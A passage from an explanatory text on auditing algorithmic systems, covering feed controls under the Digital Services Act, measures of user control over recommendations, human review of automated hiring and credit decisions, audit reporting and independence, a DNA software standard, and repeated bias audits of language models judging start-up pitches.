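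The same test works for a loan. If a bank says it refused an applicant because of her credit card debt, the auditor can resubmit the application with the debt removed and everything else unchanged. If the bank still refuses, either the reason was false or the bank left out another reason that was sufficient by itself. In both cases, she could pay off the card and still not get the loan.

An explanation also has to make sense to the person who reads it. In its 2020 public consultation on the planned Digital Services Act, the European Commission asked whether people could get enough information about why platforms recommended things to them. Ruohonen (2023), in *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, counted 583 answers that the information was insufficient and 58 that it was partly or fully sufficient. People with a complaint are more likely to answer a consultation, so these figures can't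 show how common the problem was. But the respondents' reasons suggest things to test. Some said the information was too vague, too hard to understand or available only in English.

*Why am I seeing this* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users test their own theories about why they see particular advertisements. If a woman suspects that she sees jewellery advertisements because of her sex, the tool generates several fictional people who differ mainly in sex, loads their data into a browser and collects the advertisements that real websites show them. Fifteen people tried it and reported that it helped them understand how advertisers targeted them. However, expert reviewers noticed some stereotyping in the fictional people. If the female version's browsing history includes jewellery shops, she will probably see jewellery advertisements because of that history, whether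 or not her sex has any effect.

Auditors should save dated copies of any explanations they test, because these may not stay available. The TikTok feature that Mousavi and colleagues studied was gone by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper on the Digital Services Act.

### The first official audits of feed controls

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain in their terms, in plain language, the main factors their recommender systems use and any options users have for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly where the recommendations appear. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling.

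Solarova and colleagues compared how the first yearly audits tested these duties on four platforms. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers also looked at two restrictions on advertising. Platforms may not use profiling to target advertisements at users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, and they may not target anyone by profiling based on sensitive data such as health or political opinions.

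| Platform | Control over the feed | Advertising and minors | Advertising and sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Auditors stated that YouTube could tell minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figures | Advertisers could choose only from an approved list of targeting options |
| Facebook and Instagram | Auditors checked that users could easily find and change the settings | Auditors accepted the age users had stated; Meta showed no advertisements to those it identified as minors | Contracts made advertisers responsible for the data they used |
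| TikTok | Auditors could not establish that the settings had worked throughout the period | Auditors gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because the Commission was already investigating | Auditors checked that TikTok blocked advertisements with forbidden keywords |

The Facebook and Instagram auditors' check of feed controls is the easiest to pass, because a button that users could find would pass even if it had no effect on the feed. YouTube's auditors did look at the effect, but their report doesn't give its size, so a setting that replaced one video in a hundred might have passed.

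The checks on advertising have similar gaps. A 13-year-old who claims to be 19 counts as an adult if the auditor accepts stated ages. Blocking the word "diabetes" doesn't stop an advertiser from reaching people with diabetes by targeting users interested in glucose monitors.

Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted they couldn't assess something. The other platforms received positive conclusions although their auditors faced comparable difficulties and sometimes published no supporting evidence. If regulators and customers reward positive conclusions, this pattern gives auditors a reason not to disclose what they couldn't assess.

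KPMG may have applied the rules correctly, since an auditor who lacks evidence shouldn't give a positive opinion. In that case, the problem is with the positive conclusions. The comparison can't show whether this is so, because KPMG audited only one of the platforms, and that platform was the only one with the negative conclusions.

The study covered just four reports, about 180 pages, from the first year of audits. The researchers saw only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may contain the missing methods and figures. They also couldn't check whether the auditors had done what they described. But the public also has only the published versions, which give little reason to trust the conclusions.

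A stricter test of Article 38 would use simulated accounts. The auditor could give one set a long history of cooking videos and another a long history of football videos, then switch both sets to the option without profiling. The two sets' feeds should differ no more than the feeds of accounts with identical histories. If the first set still gets more cooking videos, the platform is using the histories. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, recommends behavioural tests as an independent check on the official reports, but warns that their results can be hard to reproduce and may soon be out of date.

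The test should include every part of the service that ranks content. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found that accounts with different political leanings saw different comments under the same videos, but only for some kinds of video. A user who turned off personalisation in the main feed might not think to check the comments.

### Measuring how far users can steer recommendations

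Checking that a control has some effect doesn't measure how much influence a user has. In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proposed two measures. *Reachability* is how much users can change their own recommendations, and *stability* is how little those recommendations change when other people behave differently.

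To measure reachability, the auditor picks an item and looks for the way of reacting to the next *k* recommendations that makes the item most likely to appear afterwards:

Reachability = max over all ways of reacting of E[P(the system recommends the item after *k* rounds)]

The E stands for the average over everything the system might show in the meantime. This average matters because users can react only to what they see.

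Suppose a site shows one video at a time, about either cats or dogs, and keeps a tally of points for each user. One user has 9 points for cats and 1 for dogs, so her next video has a 10% chance of being about dogs. A like adds 5 points to a topic and a dislike removes 5. She wants more dog videos:

- The site will probably show her a cat video (90%). If she dislikes it, she has 4 points for cats and 1 for dogs, and the chance of a dog video rises to 20%.
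- If it shows her a dog video instead (10%) and she likes it, she has 9 points for cats and 6 for dogs, and the chance rises to 40%.

Her one-round reachability for dog videos is therefore 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.22. Dividing this by the original 0.10 gives a *lift* of 2.2, so she can more than double her chances in one round.

Suppose the site also uses other people's ratings. A man with similar tastes is about to rate a dog video. If he likes it, the site adds 2 points to the woman's tally for dogs, and if he dislikes it, the site removes 1. A like would raise her chance of being shown a dog video from 10% to 3/12, or 25%, and a dislike would reduce it to zero. He can change it by at most 15 percentage points, so the instability of her recommendations with respect to him is 0.15. Companies exploit this kind of instability when they flood a shop with fake reviews.

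An auditor can also apply both measures to the past. If a user's feed contains nothing but cat videos, the auditor can ask whether it would be more varied if the user had reacted differently in the past. Sharma and colleagues argue that if it would, the narrow feed does not violate the user's agency. This seems too generous to the platform if users had no way of knowing how their reactions would affect the feed.

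Reachability has a related weakness because it assumes that users find the best possible way to react, which most never will. A high value therefore shows only that control is possible, though a low value is still good evidence that users lack it.

The researchers tested the measures on about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. They compared matrix factorisation, a standard method that describes each user and film with a short list of numbers, with a neural network that processes ratings in order. On average, matrix factorisation let users change their own recommendations more but also made those recommendations less stable. For most pairs of users, its instability was close to either 0 or 1, so one person's ratings either barely affected the other's recommendations or changed them almost completely. An audit that reported only the average would not show this split.

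An auditor with black-box access can estimate both measures by making small changes to the ratings and watching the output. In these tests, that method found smaller gains in reachability than white-box access did, so a low value from a black-box audit may partly reflect a poor search.

### Pressing the buttons

On a commercial platform, auditors can use the controls available to any user and measure what changes. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, did this with TikTok's mobile app. They ran the app on simulated phones and worked out how to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts. Because these accounts shared the same history, any later difference beyond ordinary variation had to come from what each account did next.

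The topics were cooking, fitness and sports betting. For each one, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 videos and then scrolled through 200 more in the main feed, watching only those on the topic. Cooking videos made up 44.5% of the 200 shown to the cooking account, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped every video. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5% and 1.5%.

Next, the researchers tried to reverse this. In a first test with copies of a cooking account, some copies kept watching cooking videos, some skipped them, and some watched them and then pressed "Not Interested". Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the copies that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that pressed the button. The last share was not significantly different from that of an account with no interest in cooking. Pressing the button evidently had more effect than watching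 the videos.

The results were less consistent when the researchers ran the experiment five times for each topic. The button reduced the unwanted videos significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs, with no clear difference in the other five.

In the last stage, some accounts started watching the topic again after 200 videos of showing no interest. The researchers counted a *relapse* if such an account then received significantly more videos on the topic than one that kept rejecting them:

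| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after pressing "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Whether a relapse is a fault depends on what the user wants. Someone who has taken up cooking again would want the feed to respond, but someone trying to give up gambling would not.

Tests with automated accounts also don't show whether people can find the button, because the accounts are programmed to use it. TikTok puts the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, where many users may never find it. An auditor could ask a group of ordinary users to stop the app from showing them a topic, and record how many succeed and how long it takes.

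The accounts also differed from typical users in that they never liked a video, followed anyone or developed a new interest to replace the old one. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), which used data from real users, found that following accounts and liking videos had the greatest effect on personalisation. Kaplan and colleagues therefore don't claim that real users would see the same changes, and they point out that a statistically significant reduction can still fall short of what a user expects. Someone who presses "Not Interested" on a video about dieting may expect never to see another one.

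### Studying people as well as software

None of these tests shows how people change in response to a system. *Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) proposes the *sociotechnical audit*, which first records what the system does to its users, then changes what they see and measures how they respond.

The researchers used it to test whether personalised advertisements suit people better. A browser extension recorded every advertisement that 244 paid participants received for a week. In the second week, the researchers paired participants at random and swapped all advertisements between partners. Participants rated their interest in their own advertisements at 3.89 on a scale of 1 to 7, and in the swapped ones at 2.74. An ordinary algorithm audit could have recorded the advertisements but could not have measured the effect of replacing them.

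After a week of seeing a partner's advertisements, however, participants were on average 16.9% more interested in them than before. The researchers suggest that personalised advertisements may work partly because people see similar ones repeatedly. This evidence is fairly weak because everyone swapped at the same time, so no group kept its own advertisements for comparison, and the main statistical model found no significant overall change in interest between the two weeks.

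A larger experiment shows why the effect on people matters when testing an opt-out. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, and their political opinions became more conservative.

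Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following them after the switch, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed. According to a summary by the University of St.Gallen, the experiment changed opinions on current issues but not which party people identified with.

The switch did give users a chronological feed, but it didn't undo the algorithm's earlier influence on them. An auditor who tested only whether the switch worked would have missed this. A fuller test would also check whether users can see and undo what they did under that influence, for example with a list of the accounts they followed from recommendations.

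### What do users actually want?

If a feed can change what people like, an auditor can't simply check whether it gives them what they want. The platform treats clicks and viewing time as evidence of a preference that it helped to produce. Asking users doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers may reflect what they have been watching for months.

The case for relying on behaviour is that it shows what people do when it takes up their time, rather than how they want to be seen. It also doesn't depend on memory. In the first week of the advertising experiment, participants recognised only 41% of the advertisements they had seen and claimed to recognise 21% of those they hadn't. Behaviour can also reveal interests that people didn't know they had. Everybody leaves a record of their behaviour, whereas a platform that followed only stated wishes would mostly serve the few people who adjust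 their settings.

One reason to rely on what users say they want, rather than on what they click, is that they can click only on what the platform shows them. The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that companies tune their feeds for outcomes such as longer sessions and more return visits. Clicks also can't show that a user wants to behave differently. A man trying to stop gambling may watch every betting video that appears and still want never to see another. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which recommender systems tended to override people's stated long-term wishes, such as seeing a wider range of views, in favour of their past clicks.

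European regulators have recently shown that they won't assume a feed is harmless just because people watch what it shows them. In November 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act by not properly assessing or reducing the risk of repeatedly showing people similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image because they had watched such videos before (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The Commission wants fundamental changes to the feed (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*).

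An auditor can test whether users can give the system an instruction that overrides its guesses, how long the instruction lasts, and whether they can withdraw it. This is more practical than deciding which preference is the true one, which the auditor doesn't need to do. If the man trying to stop gambling tells the system "no betting videos", that instruction should still apply after he has watched one.

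The auditor can also measure how often the two kinds of evidence disagree, for example by showing people videos they recently watched to the end and asking whether they would rather not have seen them. If the auditor asks again after a few weeks with a different feed and the answers have changed, neither set of answers deserves much confidence.

Many existing controls are too crude for this kind of instruction, because they only turn personalisation on or off. Wu and colleagues designed a mock-up in which users could decide how much weight the system gave to their searches, their clicks or their friends' activity, and whether recent behaviour counted more than old behaviour. It also had a diary showing how their actions had changed their recommendations. The 19 people who tried it said these features helped them understand and influence the system. But the mock-up was not connected to a working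 recommender, so the study can't show whether adjusting the controls would have changed a real feed.

### Whether applicants have a real choice

The auditor should test notices, opt-outs and human review with someone in mind who needs a job or a loan. That person can't easily avoid the software that screens applications, as they could by deleting a video app they dislike, especially if several employers or lenders buy the software from the same vendor.

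Applicants need to receive the notice while they can still act on it. If an employer mentions the software only after a candidate has recorded a video interview, it is too late for her to prepare or ask for another format. The auditor can go through the application as a candidate would and note when the notice appears. The auditor can also ask real applicants to explain in their own words what the software assessed and what they could have done about it. If most of them don't know that software was used, the notice has failed, even if it is clearly worded.

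The opt-out rate is hard to interpret by itself. If only 1% of applicants ask for a human assessment, the rest may be satisfied with the software, may have missed the option, or may fear that using it will count against them. With the employer's permission, the auditor can test whether that fear is justified by submitting matched pairs of applications in which only one asks for a human assessment. If the auditor submits 200 pairs and the employer interviews 60 of the applicants who accept the software and 24 of those who refuse it, refusing reduces the chance of an interview from 30% to 12%. An applicant who can't pay next month's rent would then have no real choice but to accept the software.

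A delay can have the same effect as a lower chance of success. If the software replies within a day but the human assessment takes five weeks, the job may be filled before the assessment is finished. The auditor should therefore compare waiting times as well as results.

Human review is often the only way to contest a decision, and it can easily become a formality. European data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to have an employee sign off on the software's results. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. An auditor therefore has to find out what the reviewer contributes to the decision.

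Suppose a bank uses software to decide applications, and its reviewers overturn 2% of the refusals that applicants contest. Either the software makes few mistakes or the reviewers agree with almost all its decisions. To find out which, the auditor can mix 50 files with known errors into the reviewers' normal work, each refused because of its error, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. If the reviewers catch 45 of the errors, the 2% figure suggests that the software makes few mistakes. If they catch only five, applicants gain almost nothing by appealing.

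Another test is to give the same 100 applications to two groups of reviewers and show the software's score to only one group. If the reviewers who can't see the score approve 60 and those who can see it approve 25, the score is changing many of their decisions. That isn't necessarily wrong, since the score may contain useful information, but the bank shouldn't describe the review as independent.

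The auditor should also check whether successful appeals change the outcome for the people who made them. For example, the rights to correction and review that Colorado plans to introduce would do little for a job applicant if the employer corrected her file after hiring someone else. A useful measure is the share of successful appeals that led to an interview or a loan while the applicant still wanted it.

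Giving everyone the right to a human decision has drawbacks too. Human reviewers can be biased or inconsistent, and a lender that has to review all small loans by hand may stop offering them. An applicant could therefore have a genuine choice and still do worse by opting out of the automated decision. The auditor should measure error rates and differences between groups for both automated and human decisions, and the company should give applicants the results before they choose.

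## Reporting the findings, correcting the system and repeating the audit

Applicants can compare software with human reviewers only if someone publishes the results in a form they can rely on. Regulators and customers also depend on the audit report, and few of them will see the evidence behind it. The report therefore has to explain both what the auditor found and the limits of those findings.

### What a usable report contains

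For a CV-screening tool, the essential entries might look like this:

| Item | Example | What readers can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Model name and version, instructions, settings and a cut-off of 70 | Whether the auditor tested the system now in use |
| Criteria | An impact ratio of at least 0.8 for each job, fixed before testing | Whether the auditor picked a measure the tool would pass |
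| Access | Scores and logs, but no training data; the vendor set this limit | Which questions the auditor couldn't answer |
| Data and dates | 12,400 applications from January to June 2026, drawn from the complete logs | Whether the data resemble their own applicants |
| Groups left out | No data on disability; 22 applicants over 60, too few to test | Whom the result doesn't cover |
| Uncertainty | Impact ratio of 0.84 for women, with a 95% range of 0.77 to 0.91 | Whether the true ratio could be below the limit |
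| Payment | The vendor paid a fixed fee and could comment on the draft but not change it | What reason the auditor had to be lenient |

The report should also list every test the system failed and, for each failure, what the auditee has agreed to do, who is responsible for doing it and by when. If the developer's own staff ran some of the tests, readers need to know which ones.

A long report can leave most of this out. Jin and colleagues read more than 280 pages of reports on software that interprets DNA samples. The reports often described the test samples only as "varying" in the amount of DNA and in each person's share of it. One laboratory wrote that all its comparisons had come out as expected, but its charts showed several results that wrongly implicated someone. It didn't publish the exact figures, so outsiders couldn't work out how serious the errors were.

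### Who should see the report

The developer's engineers need the full report because they have to reproduce a failure before they can fix it. An employer that uses the tool also needs the report, since the employer's own cut-off or instructions may have caused the problem. A regulator should receive the full report and the underlying results. A plain-language page explaining which groups did worse and how to challenge a decision would serve most applicants better.

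People disagree more about whether to publish everything. The main argument for full publication is that outsiders can find mistakes and omissions, as critics of the Pymetrics audit did. Few organisations publish voluntarily. The maker of STRmix, a leading DNA program, counted 91 American laboratories that use it, but Jin and colleagues found only five reports, from four laboratories, in the public repository.

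However, a detailed report can expose trade secrets or show people how to game the system. It can also reveal personal information: if a report shows that an employer rejected all three of its disabled applicants, people who know them may guess who they are. Secrecy can also make companies more candid. American bank examiners keep their findings confidential, and Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Fair Lending Model* that this can encourage lenders and regulators to share information. They add that confidentiality can also entrench methods that suit the industry but work badly, because outsiders can't study them.

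These objections justify removing particular details, but not withholding the report. The auditor can merge very small groups, give the developer time to fix a weakness before publishing it, and mark each deletion and give the reason. The version of the system, the criteria, the limits on access and the source of payment are rarely trade secrets. A company that advertises a favourable result should have to publish the report behind it.

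### When the auditee pays the auditor

A company that commissions an audit chooses the auditor, negotiates the scope and decides whether to hire the same firm again, so an auditor who reports a serious fault may lose the client. The AI Now Institute warned in 2023 that broad legal duties, such as those in the Digital Services Act, let whoever does the audit limit it to the least threatening issues. The first audits under that act were inconsistent and did little to ease this concern.

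Reformers have proposed registering auditors, rotating them, paying them from public funds and banning them from working for the client afterwards. Most of these remedies have been tried in financial auditing, with mixed results.

*Registration* has worked best when combined with inspection. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors of companies listed in the United States to register with a new oversight board, which inspects their work. In 2011, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors had left the market after the Act, and that they had done poorer work than those who stayed. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux reported that foreign auditors whom the board could inspect warned more often that a client might fail than those whose governments kept inspectors out. California's AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register and will restrict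 their ties to clients, but it won't require them to pass an examination.

The case for rotating auditors is weaker. Companies listed in the European Union must generally change audit firms after ten years, and Italy has had a rotation rule since the 1970s. In a 2015 study of Italian companies, Mara Cameran and colleagues found that the quality of audited accounts was lower in the first three years after a change than later. A new auditor has to learn how the business works, and a new auditor of a complicated AI system would similarly have to learn how the system works. Auditors may still be more careful if they expect a successor to read their files, but the Italian results are an argument against frequent changes.

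Evidence is mixed on whether auditors' *later employment* by a client is linked to manipulated profits. American law makes members of an audit team wait a year before they take a senior financial post at the client. Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams found in 2004 that companies with a former partner of their audit firm among their officers or directors showed more signs of manipulating reported profits. In 2005, Marshall Geiger, David North and Brendan O'Connell found no such pattern among companies that had hired financial executives from their auditor. Neither study tested the waiting period, so its benefit is unproven, though it imposes little burden.

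*Public or pooled funding* deals with the conflict most directly, because the auditee no longer pays the auditor. Financial auditing offers little evidence on whether this works, since companies almost everywhere pay their own auditors. The best test comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had also chosen and paid their auditors. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions.

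The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the payment, the random assignment or the rechecking mattered most. A regulator could copy all of these changes by collecting a fee from every company that needs an audit, assigning the auditors and repeating a sample of their tests. But checking an AI system is harder than measuring smoke. Rechecking would work only if the criteria were precise enough for two auditors to reach the same answer.

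Even an independent auditor may achieve little if the company can ignore the result. In 2018 Facebook hired Laura Murphy, who had worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace to audit its record on civil rights. The German Marshall Fund considers them sufficiently independent, and their 89-page report of July 2020 sharply criticised the company's decisions. But Facebook did not firmly commit to carrying out their recommendations. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said it would not make "every change they call for".

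### Audit washing and the DNA software standard

*Audit washing* means using a weak or irrelevant audit to make a system look trustworthy. It can happen even when the auditor is honest. The German Marshall Fund describes a privacy assessment that Google had to obtain under a settlement with an American regulator. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, but court rulings from the same period suggested that Google had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessors had compared Google's practices with its own goals, and a company can meet modest goals while breaking the law.

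A published standard should prevent this, but the standard for DNA software shows how it can fail. The software produces a *likelihood ratio*, which states how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not. The analyst must first estimate how many people's DNA the sample contains. The standard, ASB 018, dates from 2020. Jin and colleagues found the cause in its wording and design, which let a laboratory comply without doing what the standard's developers intended:

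| Wording or design | What the developers wanted | What could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories must "address" accuracy and other measures | A comparison with limits set in advance | Reporting the error rates and calling them expected |
| Separate requirements cover performance and the analyst's inputs | Error rates for the software as analysts really use it | Giving the software the true number of contributors |
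| "Limitations" has no definition | A list of sample types on which not to use the software | Advising analysts to be careful |
| Studies must be "sufficient" | Enough samples to allow for chance | Testing consistency on a single four-person sample |
| Many requirements name no responsible party | A test by the laboratory itself | A test that the software's developer may have partly run |

Testing the software separately from the analyst's inputs may be the most serious fault. In one New York audit, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then missed several people whose DNA was present. Two other laboratories gave the software the correct number, which an analyst with a real crime-scene sample doesn't know. Their error rates therefore apply to a process that isn't used in real cases.

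In tests by the Maryland State Police, the software wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of people whose DNA was not in the sample and missed up to 16% of those whose DNA was. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had never written down what it expected, so the tests had no criterion for failure.

Jin and colleagues read ASB 018 as permissively as they could, so an accreditation body might reject some of these reports. Only Maryland claims that its report complies with the standard, and three of the five reports are older than it. Still, if laboratories could satisfy the standard with work they had done before it existed, it required little new from them.

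Flexible wording lets a standard cover laboratories that handle different kinds of cases, but the standard can still require each laboratory to set its own limit. It could require a laboratory to state the highest acceptable error rate for each type of sample before testing, and to stop using the software on any type where the error rate exceeds that limit, instead of telling it to "address" accuracy. Jin and colleagues also recommend involving people from outside the laboratories in drafting, such as defence lawyers, who have good reason to look for loopholes.

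### What makes lenders correct their models

American lenders have had to deal with the results of fairness tests for decades, because laws from 1968 and 1974 forbid discrimination in mortgages and other credit. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators to find out how lenders do this. Everyone they interviewed at an institution covered by these laws described a dedicated fair-lending team.

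The lenders first sort their models by risk and most closely scrutinise those that approve or price loans. Reviewers then check the inputs, which some sort into green, yellow and red lists. They ban red inputs, such as race or an obvious stand-in for it, and analyse yellow ones further. For the riskiest models, they also compare outcomes between groups, often with impact ratios. They usually infer race from names and addresses. One engineer said that testing mostly covered race and sex, although the law protects other groups too. Lenders saw little reason to go further while regulators seemed satisfied.

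If the test reveals a disparity, many lenders look for a *less discriminatory algorithm*, a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most use *drop-one analysis*, in which they remove one input, retrain the model and compare the results, then repeat for the other inputs. A few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance.

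How much performance a lender is willing to lose can decide whether it adopts a fairer model. Lenders often measure performance by the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random borrower who repaid above a random one who defaulted. Suppose removing one input lowers the AUC from 0.800 to 0.796, a loss of 0.5%, and raises the impact ratio from 0.74 to 0.83. A lender that tolerates a 1% loss would adopt the new model, while a lender that tolerates no loss would keep the old one.

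Several interviewees had worked with firms that accepted practically no loss in model performance. One had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Another objected that firms may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The business side makes the final decision and can overrule the fair-lending team. When it keeps a model with a disparity, staff often write a memo for the regulator that lists the tests and gives the reasons for rejecting each alternative. Some firms seem to care more about producing this justification than about finding a better model.

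Legal caution also makes models harder to correct. Lenders worry that using race while building a model could itself count as discrimination, so many keep demographic data from the engineers who build it. Some also withhold the test results. One engineer described colleagues who were told to change the model but not what was wrong with it.

The interviewees acted mostly because of regulators' examinations. Examiners visit lenders routinely, whereas the EEOC almost always waits for a complaint before investigating an employer. An interviewee at one lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and worried more about an unpleasant examination than about a lawsuit.

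These are the interviewees' own accounts, and none come from smaller lenders. The study didn't measure whether borrowers were treated more fairly as a result. Regulatory pressure has weakened since the interviews. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises many lenders, announced that it would no longer examine lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone. It later removed disparate-impact liability from its rule on equal credit. If the interviewees are right about what motivates lenders, many will now do less testing.

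### Whether naming companies works

Independent researchers can't send examiners into a company, but they can name it when they publish their findings. Buolamwini and Gebru named Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in *Gender Shades* after sharing the results with them. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' products in August 2018 with the same photographs and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

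Within seven months, the three named companies had released new versions with error rates 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women and 5.7 to 8.3 points lower overall. Of the two companies not named before, Amazon had a product that misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos had one that misclassified 22.5%.

The contrast suggests that publicity helped, but the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's products at the start, so they may have been improving too, and the named companies may already have been working on new versions. Retesting on the same photographs also doesn't show how much the products improved on other pictures. Auditors checking a correction should add cases that the developer has never seen.

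Publicly naming a company in an audit probably works best when the fault is easy to understand and the company's customers care about it. Bad publicity is less of a threat to a supplier of scoring software that few applicants have heard of. Raji and Buolamwini wrote in *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023) that researchers still struggled to understand the real-world impact of such audits.

### How long a result stays true

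A correction lasts only as long as the corrected system, and many organisations now rent a language model that its provider can change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how such changes affect an audit by repeating the same test over 13 months. Models from five providers received a short start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name and university varied, to signal gender, one of six origins, and an elite or less prestigious education.

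Each run tested 216 versions of the founder 25 times each, for a total of 5,400 calls to the model. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. In October 2026, six models each judged six different pitches. All the runs together made 248,400 calls.

The most consistent bias favoured founders from elite universities. It appeared in all 16 runs that used the original pitch and in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch tested in October 2026. All three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini doesn't call this preference unfair, because education is not a protected characteristic and investors might have a sound reason to consider it. The preference is useful here because it was large enough to track over time.

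The table shows how much more the models invested in founders from elite universities than in other founders, and in women than in men. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the amounts varied, so 0.5 means a difference of half the typical spread.

| Models compared | Elite university | Women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026 | 0.47, then 0.37 | 0.18, then 0.22 |
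| GPT-4.1 and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol, both in September 2026 | 0.37, then 0.34 | 0.22, then 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 2026 | 0.42, then 0.41 | 0.22, then 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 in 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026 | 0.24, then 0.77 | 0.19, then 0.54 |
| Mistral Large 2411 in 2025 and Mistral Large 2512 in 2026 | 0.23, then 0.51 | 0.07, then 0.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in September and October 2026 | 0.71, then 0.88 | 0.41, then 0.50 |

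Every run with the original pitch favoured women, though sometimes only slightly. The advantage was larger in three of the four successor models, but only DeepSeek's increase remained significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests.

The results on *origin* were much less stable. In 2025 GPT-4.1 invested 0.30 standard deviations more in founders with French names than in those with white American names. A year later the difference had disappeared. The advantage for Roma names fell from 0.24 to 0.17, and a small advantage for Han Chinese names became a small disadvantage. Each origin had only six names, which Facchini hadn't checked with human raters. None of these changes was significant by itself in the stricter test, which allowed for differences between individual names. The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed comes from all nine measured effects together.

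The form of a model's bias could also change. In 2025, DeepSeek's model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,400 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,400 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk.

### Changed services and replaced models

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. In a *changed service*, the provider keeps the same model but changes its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. In a *replaced model*, the provider withdraws the model or uses its name for another one. Since 8 October 2026, for example, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

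By then, three of the four models from 2025 were no longer available in the way Facchini had used them, and OpenAI was about to schedule GPT-4.1's shutdown for January 2027. Providers usually publish the date when they replace a model, but they seldom publish the dates of changes to a service, and customers may not notice those changes in the model's answers.

Facchini can't tell which kind of change affected GPT-4.1. The 2025 records don't show which model answered, although the test instructions were identical, character for character. Facchini repeated each model's run only once after five weeks, which is too little to establish how much results normally vary. For the other providers, a successor model's results also reflect the year between the tests. Facchini developed the explanation after seeing the results from both Septembers, so another study should test it on new data.

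Providers' stated notice periods for established models ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral both had a general policy of six months' notice, but each gave three months for its model in the study. A customer who has just paid for a yearly audit could therefore lose the audited model before the next audit is due.

### When to repeat the audit

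Facchini proposes repeating audits when the model changes instead of on a fixed schedule. A shutdown notice, a redirected model name or a new version number would trigger a new audit. Providers would have to announce such changes and identify the exact model version in every response. The deployer would use a fixed version where possible and keep a record of the version identifiers and the test instructions, so that a later auditor could tell a change in the model from a change in the test. An organisation that runs a downloaded model on its own computers already controls when the model changes.

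This proposal is weak because nobody can respond to a change they don't know about. A deployer can partly make up for this by repeating a small test every week. An employer, for example, might keep 500 matched pairs of applications and track the gap between the groups. If the two applications get different answers in a tenth of the pairs, chance alone could move the measured gap by up to about 4 percentage points between two weeks. The test would therefore catch only large changes, but it needs few resources and would show when a full audit is urgent.

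A yearly deadline is still worth keeping as a backstop, because the employer may change its cut-off or instructions, and different people may start to apply, even if the model never changes. Each report should therefore give an expiry date and list the events that would make it invalid sooner.

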